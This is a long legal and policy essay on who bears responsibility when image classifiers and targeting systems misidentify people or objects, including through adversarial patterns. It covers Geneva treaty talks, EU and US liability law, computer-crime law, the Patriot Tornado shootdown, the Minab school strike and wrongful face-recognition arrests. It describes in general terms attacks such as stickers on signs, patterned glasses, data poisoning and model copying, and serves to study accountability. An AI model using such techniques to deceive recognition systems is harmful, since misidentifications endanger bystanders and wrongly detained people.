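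One reply is that anyone who deploys an unreliable weapon accepts the risk of its errors. An officer who orders long-range shelling is responsible for shells that predictably go astray. Sparrow accepted this for weapons that are merely unpredictable, and a deceived detector falls in that category, so his argument applies only weakly to present systems. Accepting a 1 percent risk of killing the passengers is still morally different from killing them knowingly, so the commander may deserve less blame than the deaths seem to call for.

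Another reply is that large organisations have always caused harm for which no single member is fully to blame, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023) summarises an article by Patrick Taylor Smith, who argues that an understanding of collective responsibility can help resolve this difficulty for autonomous weapons too. An air force could then be to blame as a whole for skipping a test that no individual had the job of ordering. This explains who should apologise and pay compensation, but it leaves a criminal court with no individual to try.

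Rules can close much of the gap by assigning responsibility in advance. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed in 2016 that states should compensate victims of serious violations by autonomous weapons without proof of fault. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued that year that society could set a tolerable failure rate for such weapons, as it does for bridges, and blame whoever lets a weapon exceed it. Deception weakens the comparison with bridges, because an enemy can raise a detector's failure rate overnight. A government would have to set the rate for specific conditions, including a particular adversary, and retest weapons as the enemy changed its deceptive patterns.

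### Whether a known weakness narrows the gap

In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) bring adversarial examples into this debate. They count unclear responsibility among the main objections to autonomous weapons and argue that deliberate manipulation makes human control both more necessary and harder to achieve. A weapon that is predictable in ordinary use may suddenly become unpredictable when an enemy interferes.

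They also say that adversarial attacks are already happening systematically against real-world systems, but their example is an experiment in which scientists used a projector to make a classifier identify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The experiment shows that the equipment is cheap, but not that enemies are using it.

When someone deliberately makes a pattern to fool a detector, that person may also be responsible for the result, a possibility Matthias and Sparrow did not consider. If an enemy officer used the pattern to get a bus's passengers killed, the officer intended the deaths and there is no responsibility gap. The gap is wider when the same detector mislabels a bus because of mud or snow. Investigators may be unable to tell these cases apart.

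Adversarial examples have been publicised enough that a commander in 2026 cannot credibly claim that nobody could have imagined a printed pattern fooling a detector. The commander can still say that they did not foresee a particular pattern on a particular bus, but people are commonly blamed for foreseeable kinds of accident without having predicted the specific one. For example, a driver with worn brakes can be blamed for hitting a pedestrian without having known who would step into the road.

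Known weaknesses considerably narrow the gap in moral responsibility and strengthen the case that the state failed to take feasible precautions. They help a prosecution at the ICC much less, because awareness of a risk is not enough there. A general warning can also be too vague to guide anyone. Every neural network has some adversarial examples, so telling a commander that "the detector can be fooled" is less helpful than a test report stating which patterns fool it, at what heights and how often.

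Amoroso and colleagues want a person to serve as a fail-safe, because no human operator would mistake a slightly altered school bus for an ostrich. This works if the operator has a clear picture and enough time, but less well if the picture is a thermal image of a vehicle a few dozen pixels long. The software's explanations may not help the operator. In one experiment they describe, a classifier correctly labelled a manipulated picture of a truck, but its explanation module attributed the label entirely to the cloudy sky behind the truck.

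One proposal for making responsibility traceable is a "glass box", a secure record of each engagement showing whether operators exercised the required control. An international body could ask for the record if it had evidence of illegal use. A record that also included the original image and the model version would help investigators test whether an adversarial pattern had caused a misidentification.

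### The treaty talks in Geneva

The glass box would need a treaty. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons. States disagree over whether to add specific prohibitions and limits, and whether these should be binding.

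In early September 2026, government experts met in Geneva to finish a draft of possible elements. According to Adevărul, the United States and Russia spent about 15 hours on the last day pressing for changes. The final text no longer required the weapons to work predictably and reliably, or a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. Those two clauses were the most relevant to adversarial attacks, because the first would have given states a reason to demand evidence of robustness and the second would have required a human fail-safe.

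The convention's review conference followed, running from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol, A News reports. The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

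| Participant | Position |
|---|---|
| Brazil, Austria, New Zealand and four other states | Proposed starting negotiations on a legally binding agreement |
| Nearly 100 states | Wanted a binding treaty soon |
| United States, Russia and Israel | Opposed binding commitments |
| Red Cross | Wanted an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument |

The first row comes from NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), and the next two from The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a decision. In October, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

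According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government argues that automated target identification can make strikes more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. That may be true where nobody interferes with the software, but a comparison with human operators would have to include attempts to deceive both. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots warned of indiscriminate attacks and weaker accountability in a joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

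The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Discussing its 2021 position, Amoroso and colleagues quote its definition of an unpredictable weapon as one whose effects people cannot "sufficiently understand, predict and explain". If the possibility of an adversarial pattern were enough to make a weapon unpredictable, the ban would cover almost any autonomous weapon that uses a neural network to recognise targets. Otherwise, the instrument's drafters would need to specify how much resistance to deception is sufficient. Neither the US directive nor JSP 936 contains such a threshold.

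## Liability of makers, users and deceivers under domestic law

Domestic courts can order compensation or punish a deceiver without a new treaty. Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign, a car's software reads it as a speed limit, and the car hits a pedestrian. Or suppose a shoplifter wears glasses with a printed pattern, the shop's camera system matches her face to another customer's, and guards detain that customer. The pedestrian and the customer could each seek compensation from the maker of the vision system, the person or company using it, and the deceiver. The deceiver is most to blame but may be impossible to find or unable to pay, so victims will often depend on claims against the maker or the user.

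### Makers under the EU's new directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software, even if nobody was careless. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so courts have had no opportunity to decide how it applies to adversarial patterns. The original text gave the date as 9 December, which still appears in the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products* (2024). The old rules cover only products sold before 9 December, so neither set of rules would have covered products first sold on that day. A correction in May 2026 changed the date to 8 December so that the directive covers them.

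A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and Article 7 lists reasonably foreseeable use and "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements" among them. Weak protection against tampering can therefore make a car defective even if every part works as designed. The articles do not mention adversarial examples or set a required level of resistance. The pedestrian could argue that cars regularly pass signs with graffiti and stickers, so the software must handle them correctly. The maker could reply that nobody is entitled to expect immunity from every pattern, since no known defence provides it.

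Under Article 13, courts may not reduce the maker's liability to the victim when a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage. Suppose the pedestrian's losses are €100,000 and a court considers the person who placed the stickers 80 percent to blame. The pedestrian can still claim the full €100,000 from the maker, which may then try to recover money from that person under national law. But the pedestrian must show that the car was defective, and a court may reduce the compensation if the pedestrian was also at fault.

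Proving a defect in a neural network is difficult, especially if someone has removed the stickers by the time investigators arrive. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the car's logs. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can rebut either presumption. The maker has to disclose only evidence it has, so disclosure is of little help if the car never stored the camera image.

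A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Researchers published the sticker attack on stop signs in 2018, so the maker of a car sold in 2027 could hardly claim that nobody could have discovered the general weakness. It could still argue that the defect was a vulnerability to one new pattern, which nobody could have discovered. The directive does not settle how broadly to define the defect. Member states may remove this defence for some products.

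Makers also have to keep their software safe after the sale. A manufacturer is normally not liable for a defect that arose later, but this exception does not apply if the defect was caused by the lack of a safety update the manufacturer could have supplied. If researchers publish an effective attack after a car is sold and the maker could counter it with an update, the maker may be liable for leaving the car unprotected.

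The detained customer has a weaker claim than the pedestrian. The directive covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but fear during a few hours of detention may not qualify. The customer could instead claim under national law or the EU's data-protection rules, which the directive leaves in place and which allow compensation for distress.

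### Design defects and negligence in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law. In many states, a claimant who alleges a design defect has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Other states ask, at least for some products, what safety an ordinary consumer expects. A negligence claim depends on whether the maker took reasonable care. Judge Learned Hand gave a well-known formula for this in 1947, under which it is careless to omit a precaution if

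B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose that checking each sign against a stored map would cost $20 per car. Without the check, each car has a one-in-a-million chance over its lifetime of causing a $5 million injury because of an altered sign. The expected loss is $5, so omitting the check is not careless. If attacks became ten times as common, the expected loss would be $50 and the maker should add the check.

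A more robust network can also be a poor alternative design. Suppose adversarial training makes the software misread one more ordinary sign in 10,000, while one sign in a million carries adversarial stickers. For every million signs, the training causes 100 extra misreadings and prevents at most one. The claimant would do better to propose a precaution that does not reduce everyday accuracy, such as the map.

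A maker may also argue that the deceiver's crime broke the chain of responsibility. US courts often reject this argument if the crime was foreseeable. Because attacks have been published, a maker, like a commander, can hardly claim that nobody could have imagined one. But publication does not show that attacks are likely, and most of the published ones failed on the cars that Wang and colleagues tested. The manufacturer of the one car that missed a sign has a weaker defense than its competitors because the researchers told it about the flaw. If it did nothing, a jury could find that it ignored a known danger.

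NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks could help show what a careful maker should know. US courts can treat this voluntary guidance as evidence of reasonable care, but they are not bound by it. A maker that had never considered attacks described in a government publication would look careless. But the taxonomy sets no minimum standard, and it also describes the limits of known defences, which a maker could cite to argue that no safer design existed. Showing that competitors did no better would not settle the case either, because an industry's usual practice can itself be careless. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, although most of their industry did without them.

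Victims in some US states can also recover less than the EU directive would allow. If a jury assigned 80 percent of the blame to an unknown person who placed stickers and 20 percent to the maker, some states would limit the maker's payment to 20 percent of the damages.

### Suppliers of military systems

A company that sells a target detector to the US armed forces may have an extra defence, which comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash, and his father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The government's contract required a hatch that opened outward. The court ruled that federal law blocks such a claim if three conditions hold:

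- The government approved precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The U.S. Supreme Court described the limits of this defence in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). A Taliban operative employed on a US base in Afghanistan had carried out a suicide bombing, and an injured soldier sued the contractor responsible for supervising the bomber. A lower court dismissed the claim because it arose from combat activities under military command. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the poor supervision. It explained that *Boyle* protects a contractor only if the government directed the conduct that the claimant challenges. The defence generally does not cover stock models or defects that the specifications did not address.

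Suppose an air force orders a detector that must recognise 90 percent of tanks, and the contract does not mention adversarial patterns. If a pattern on a bus's roof then makes the detector label the bus as a tank, the supplier probably can't use the government contractor defence, because it could have met the contract and still made the detector more robust. The supplier has a stronger case if the air force prescribed a particular network, rejected adversarial training because it reduced ordinary accuracy, and knew the risk. A contract that merely repeated the Pentagon's demand for "sufficient confidence" against realistic countermeasures would hardly count as a precise specification.

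The warning requirement covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so, like the criminal law, it favours a company that never tests its detector.

The families of the bus passengers would face other obstacles. The US government is immune from claims arising from wartime combat, and a supplier could argue that the military made the decision to strike. After a US warship using the Aegis air-defence system shot down an Iranian airliner, a federal appeals court in 1992 dismissed claims against companies involved in building the system. It is uncertain how much of that ruling survives *Hencely*, in which the injured man was an American soldier and the contractor had allegedly broken its instructions.

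The EU directive has no exclusion for military products and no equivalent of the *Boyle* defence. A supplier can avoid liability if the defect resulted from compliance with legal requirements, but a customer's specification is not normally one. Families abroad would still have to persuade a court that EU law governs a strike outside Europe.

### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples and poisoned training data. The article sets no limit on how often a system may fail.

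A camera system that identifies people at a distance is generally high-risk under the EU AI Act, so Article 15 would apply to the shop's supplier. The shop would have to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Two people would have to confirm a match before the guards acted on it, although the Act allows exceptions for police and border authorities. Two careful reviewers would probably notice that the woman in patterned glasses was not the other customer.

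Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. The Act leaves them to separate vehicle-approval rules, and the European Commission must incorporate the high-risk requirements into those rules when it updates them. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Article 15 therefore applies to the maker of a shop camera but not to the European maker of a drone's target detector.

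The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as face identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own safety laws.

The delay also affects claims for compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. A court might well treat Article 15 as such a requirement, but claimants won't be able to rely on a breach of it for almost a year after the directive takes effect.

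Users are not normally liable under the directive, which covers manufacturers, importers and other suppliers. A business that heavily retrains a face-matching system could count as a manufacturer if the change creates a new risk the original maker had not foreseen. Otherwise, victims have to show that the user broke national law. A driver who passes a plainly readable stop sign because the dashboard shows a speed limit is likely to be at fault, since the display only assists the driver. A passenger in a driverless car has no duty to watch the road.

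### Whether tricking a machine is hacking

Prosecutors can use ordinary criminal law to charge the person who put stickers on the stop sign. Defacing road signs is generally an offence, and endangering or injuring people is a more serious one. But computer-crime law could add heavy penalties and apply to people who damaged nothing. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) examined whether the main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), covers such attacks. Three of them had helped to develop the stop-sign attack.

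The CFAA makes it an offence to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. It is also an offence to knowingly transmit "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally cause damage to a computer without authorisation. Courts interpret "computer" broadly enough to include a mobile phone, so a car's vision system probably qualifies.

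Calo and colleagues imagine the founder of a driverless-car company who defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant, causing one of the competitor's cars to crash and injure someone. A prosecutor could argue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) that the founder transmitted information from the sign to the car. A court had earlier applied the statute to a man who jammed a police radio system with a signal, and courts tend to read it broadly when public safety is at stake. The CFAA would almost certainly apply if the founder had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software.

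The founder's lawyer could reply that he did not bypass any security and that the car received the image through a camera meant to receive images. Calling a change in the scenery a transmission also stretches the meaning of the word. In one case, a gambler found that pressing buttons in a certain order made a poker machine declare him the winner. The court held that he had not violated the CFAA because he had not circumvented any security. Calo and colleagues considered the arguments about equally strong and concluded that the law was unclear.

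The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) makes the access offence much harder to apply to adversarial patterns. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, had taken money to search a licence-plate database with his own valid login. The court decided by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because his login gave him access to the database whatever his motive. The test, which the court called a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", is whether a person may enter a system or a particular part of it. Someone who puts stickers on a sign does not enter any part of the car's computer or obtain information from it.

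The damage offence fits the stickers better, but *Van Buren* did not concern it. The U.S. Supreme Court did remark in that case that the statute's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harm to data or systems. This helps the defence, because the car's software works as it did before. A prosecutor could answer that the definition of damage includes impairing the integrity of information, and that the car now holds false information about the sign. Neither argument is clearly stronger, and *Van Buren* leaves the question open.

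### Researchers who test systems

The CFAA has no exception for research. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) assessed the risk for a legitimate customer of an online image-recognition service whose terms of use were modelled on Google's. US courts disagreed at the time about whether breaking such terms could be a crime, so the table gives some of the paper's assessments under each reading of the access offence, and under the damage offence.

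| What the researcher does | Access offence, narrow reading | Access offence, broad reading | Damage offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits an altered image to get a wrong label | No | No | No |
| Copies the model by sending many queries | No | Possible | No |
| Poisons the training data through user feedback | No | Possible | Yes |
| Tampers with a model while others download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |

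Siva Kumar and colleagues correctly predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading. That reading lowers the legal risk for researchers who build a substitute model by querying a commercial service. Poisoning a live system is still legally risky because it can damage the model.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether a gate must be a technical barrier, such as a password, or whether a written rule is enough, according to ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law*. The digital-rights group EFF reads most of the opinion as requiring a technical barrier. If a written rule is enough, a company could still threaten researchers with legal action for testing its service after it has forbidden them to.

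In May 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges for good-faith security research. That policy does not prevent companies from suing, and the department can change it. Researchers are safest when they test equipment they own or have permission to use, away from the public, as Wang and colleagues did. Putting the same patterns on a real road sign could endanger drivers and break other laws.

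Siva Kumar and colleagues argue that the narrow reading improves security in the long run. Terms of use mostly deter honest researchers, since criminals ignore them. A company that can't rely on its terms also has more reason to build technical protection, and it can still sue for breach of contract. Calo and colleagues want Congress to exempt research explicitly. They also suggest that the Federal Trade Commission, which already acts against companies with poor data security, should scrutinise makers whose systems are too easy to trick.

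### People who avoid surveillance

A broad reading of computer-crime law could also cover people who wear patterned clothing or make-up to fool cameras. Calo and colleagues point out that a court which treated defacing a stop sign as hacking would struggle to explain why fooling a camera is different. Physical harm can't be the distinction, because the CFAA does not always require it when the target is a government computer used for national security. On that logic, a traveller who wore make-up to confuse airport cameras could commit a federal crime. Calo and colleagues think most people would regard avoiding face recognition as a reasonable way to protect privacy. After *Van Buren*, such a prosecution would probably have to rely on the damage offence.

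In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Albert, Penney and colleagues worry mainly that engineers treat everyone who deceives a system as an attacker. A face-recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against one also works against the other. If protesters switch to patterned clothing, a government may respond with more invasive methods, such as recognising people by how they walk. Albert and colleagues want vendors to refuse to harden systems for governments that use them against peaceful protesters, but concede that such voluntary commitments have done little to stop abuses of commercial spyware.

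A pattern can be illegal even if the person using it has a lawful purpose. Some places restrict masks at demonstrations, and US states regulate what drivers may put on or around a number plate. Florida, for example, forbids material that interferes with the ability to record the plate, so a patterned frame could be illegal even if people can read the plate easily.

Liability also depends on how the pattern affects other people. A jacket that merely prevents detection leaves the camera's owner without a record, while glasses that cause a shoplifter to be identified as another customer expose that customer to detention. If the shoplifter chose the glasses to be identified as someone else, she can hardly claim to be protecting her privacy, and the customer could sue her for the foreseeable result. A wearer who wanted only to avoid recognition, and had no reason to expect a match with anyone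 else, would be much harder to blame.

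## Investigations of real misidentifications and who was held responsible

The cases below show how inquiries and courts assign blame when a recognition or targeting process makes a mistake. None involves a known adversarial pattern. In 2003 a US missile battery shot down a British jet that its software had classified as a missile. In February 2026 US missiles hit an Iranian school that a military database still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. American police have arrested innocent people after software matched their faces to pictures of a suspect.

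### A British jet classified as a missile

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members, Kevin Main and David Williams. The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry's findings in 2004.

A Patriot battery uses radar, and its software classifies objects by how they move instead of what they look like. The Tornado was flying towards the battery, and the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The board found the criteria for this label too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq might have.

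The battery also sent the Tornado a coded radio challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The board thought the aircraft's reply equipment had probably lost power without warning the crew.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and both the label and the missing reply pointed to an enemy missile. They might have recognized the mistake if they had had a fuller picture of the air traffic, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Their training emphasized reacting quickly and trusting the system, and included little about false alarms. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed.

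The board listed contributory factors and did not blame the crew. Neither government has announced any punishment. A crew that honestly mistakes a friendly jet for an incoming missile commits no war crime, and negligence is hard to prove against soldiers who acted as they were trained.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined the Patriot's record in the war. It pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, so the units had probably observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that volume, even a one-in-a-million error was likely. The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's main actions. The problems had not been corrected by 2 April, ten days after the Tornado was shot down, when another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

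### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry anonymously described its findings to Bloomberg, whose account the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Outsiders cannot check the officials' claims against the inquiry's evidence.

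Reported death tolls differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports a UN fact-finding mission's total of at least 178 civilians killed in two strikes that day. Of these, 22 died in the city of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. The article also cites Iranian state media's figure of 168. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026).

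The school was built on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the US database never recorded the change. Satellite pictures show that by 2017 walls separated the school from the base and the two had separate entrances. A picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. One US analyst noticed changes in 2019, but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. In March 2026 The New York Times reported a preliminary US finding that officers at Central Command, which ran the operation, had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

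Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the school in turn. Such reviews protect civilians only if they are independent. Suppose each of five reviewers has an even chance of noticing that a record is wrong. If each one checks the site afresh, all five miss the error about 3 percent of the time. If the first checks the site and the other four only confirm that the record says "military", the error goes unnoticed half the time. The New Indian Express similarly says that the same wrong assumption seems to have passed several human and technical checks.

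The reviewers also had little time. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's planning platform, had cut much of the staff work of preparing lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Such a review was customary but not mandatory, and the officials could not tell whether it would have exposed the error.

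According to the officials, some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. The addition shows that such a check was possible, but not that Palantir had promised one before the strike.

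The known error was in a record that people had failed to update. The published accounts do not show that an image classifier mistook the school for a military building, or that an AI system decided to attack it. Maven's recognition models make many mistakes, but a model that compared the old record with a recent satellite picture might have helped in this case.

The Pentagon began its full inquiry in March. The officials said that by September it had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had published nothing and still described the strike as under investigation. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the US military had also delayed a related intelligence review.

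### The UN mission's finding and its critics

The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran published its report on 17 September 2026. The mission had interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, photographs and videos. The United States had not answered its requests for information.

The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. This standard of proof is lower than that required for a criminal conviction. The mission concluded that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian, that its building was the intended point of impact, and that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Anzalone (2026) reports in *UN Report* that the mission called this failure "beyond mere negligence". According to the passage quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds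 grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, US forces were "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly.

That newspaper's copy of the Reuters story also includes a claim, which Reuters later withdrew, that the United States had intelligence that a senior commander was at the site. The corrected version, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (Le Poidevin, 2026), refers instead to a Revolutionary Guard naval complex nearby. This matters for blame because acting on a fresh report about a commander would be a different failure from relying on an old database entry.

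The mission inferred, partly from the repeated hits, that the missiles had not gone astray, according to Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children*. This is good evidence that somebody aimed at the building, but it does not show that they knew it was a school.

The evidence for recklessness is weaker. The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission considered public statements in which the president and the defense secretary dismissed legal obligations. These statements may show the leaders' attitude, but they do not establish what any commander knew about this building. The analyst's 2019 note would be better evidence if someone preparing the strike turned out to have read it.

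The word "indiscriminate" is also open to argument. Human Rights Watch explains that it includes attacks not directed at a specific military objective, and the school was not one, though most people would not call an attack indiscriminate when the missiles hit the building US forces had apparently aimed at. It is harder to say whether an attacker who wrongly believed the building was military can have committed this crime.

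Two legal commentators doubt the mission's reasoning but do not defend the strike. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) calls the mission's analysis unconvincing, although its author has no doubt that US forces committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing, in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*.

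Whether anyone faces trial depends on the court. The UN tribunal that convicted General Galić accepted recklessness as sufficient, but the International Criminal Court normally would not. Neither Iran nor the United States is a member of the International Criminal Court, so it could hear the case only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the matter, and the United States could veto a referral. An American court martial could apply US military law, including its rules on negligence.

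The mission called for full reparations to the victims, and Human Rights Watch wants the United States to discipline or prosecute those responsible. The White House dismissed the UN body's work as "unserious nonsense". By late September the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility or announced any sanctions or payments.

### Arrests after face-recognition matches

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, and he later obtained money and new rules. A thief had stolen watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in 2018, and the Michigan State Police compared a blurred still from the shop's video with 49 million photographs. According to The New York Times, the search returned 243 candidates, and Williams's expired driving-licence photo ranked ninth. An examiner judged it the best match.

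A search of this size can produce many false matches even if the software is rarely wrong. If photographs of different people match once in a million comparisons, searching 49 million photographs gives about 49 false matches, and every match is false if the thief's picture is not in the collection.

A detective then showed six photographs, including Williams's, to a security contractor who had seen the video but not the theft. She picked Williams, but her choice added little evidence because the software had selected his photograph for its resemblance to the man in the same video. Police arrested Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

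Williams sued the city. Under a settlement of June 2024, Detroit agreed to the following:

- The city pays $300,000.
- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face-recognition result, or a photo line-up that directly follows one.
- Police may not put someone in a line-up after a search unless independent, reliable evidence links that person to the crime.
- Officers receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
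- The police audit cases since 2017 in which they used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce these terms for four years. They address the detective's failure to look for independent evidence, but do not require more accurate software. The police had reason to know of the danger, because Detroit's police chief had said in 2020 that the software by itself would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time.

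In 2019 police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks after software misidentified him, and he spent ten days in jail. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff over a carjacking in February 2023, also after a software misidentification. She was eight months pregnant, but the video did not show a visibly pregnant woman. The victim had picked her out of a photo line-up. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2025, ruling that she had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause. A misidentified person may therefore receive no compensation if a witness repeats the software's mistake.

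In January 2025 The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face-recognition matches. It also found 15 police departments that had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime. The true number of wrongful arrests may be much higher, because many departments do not tell defendants that they used the software.

### Who could have stopped the error

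In each case, somebody had a chance to catch the mistake before it harmed anyone.

| Case | Source of the error | Who could have caught it | Who investigated | Who was sanctioned or paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Broad criteria for labelling missiles, and no reply to the radio challenge | The designers in testing, or the battery's crew with more time and a fuller air picture | A British board of inquiry and US military bodies | No announced sanction |
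| Minab, 2026 | A database entry that nobody had updated | Intelligence analysts, target reviewers and commanders | The Pentagon, whose findings are unpublished, and a UN mission | No announced sanction or payment by late September |
| Robert Williams, 2020 | A false face match and a line-up based on it | The examiner, the detective and whoever approved the warrant | His lawyers, through a civil lawsuit | Detroit paid $300,000 and changed its rules |

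The amount of harm does not explain who received compensation. Williams could sue the city in an ordinary court, and his lawyers could use the lawsuit to obtain police records. Families in Minab have no easy way to sue in a US court and no access to the Pentagon's files.

If deception had caused any of these errors, the deceiver might also be to blame, but the people who failed to check would still be responsible for that failure. If an enemy had transmitted signals that made the Tornado look like a missile, the crew that shot it down would still have lacked a full air picture. If a suspect had worn patterned glasses to resemble Williams, the suspect would share the blame for Williams's arrest, but the detective would still have needed independent evidence. At Minab, an enemy could have planted a false record instead of painting a pattern, and a recent satellite picture could have exposed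 that record as easily as the outdated one.

### Telling a crafted input from an ordinary error

An investigator who wants to know why a drone's detector labeled a bus "tank" needs the original camera frames, the exact version of the model, the software that prepared the frames, and a record of what the operator saw and did. She can then run the same frames through the same model and see whether it gives the same label. If it does not, the record is incomplete or wrong, or the system includes a random step whose settings nobody saved.

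The model version matters because armies may retrain a detector every few weeks. A newer version might label the bus correctly, but that would not explain what the old one did.

After reproducing the error, the investigator can change one part of the image at a time. If she covers a pattern on the roof and the label returns to "bus", the pattern contributed to the error. She then replaces it with random patterns of the same size. If nearly all of them also produce "tank", the detector often misidentifies buses with decorated roofs. If only 3 of 1,000 do, the original pattern is unusual.

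An unusual pattern does not prove intent. If drones had filmed 1,000 buses with different harmless decorations, the detector would have misidentified about three by chance. The investigator is examining a bus because its misidentification led to a strike, so it could be one of these chance errors.

Testing the pattern on other models may provide another clue. Someone without access to the drone's software would probably have computed the pattern on an openly available detector. If the pattern fools one such detector from almost every angle, while random patterns do not, someone may have designed it for that detector. Finding the same unusual pattern on several vehicles, or a file containing it on a captured laptop, would be stronger evidence.

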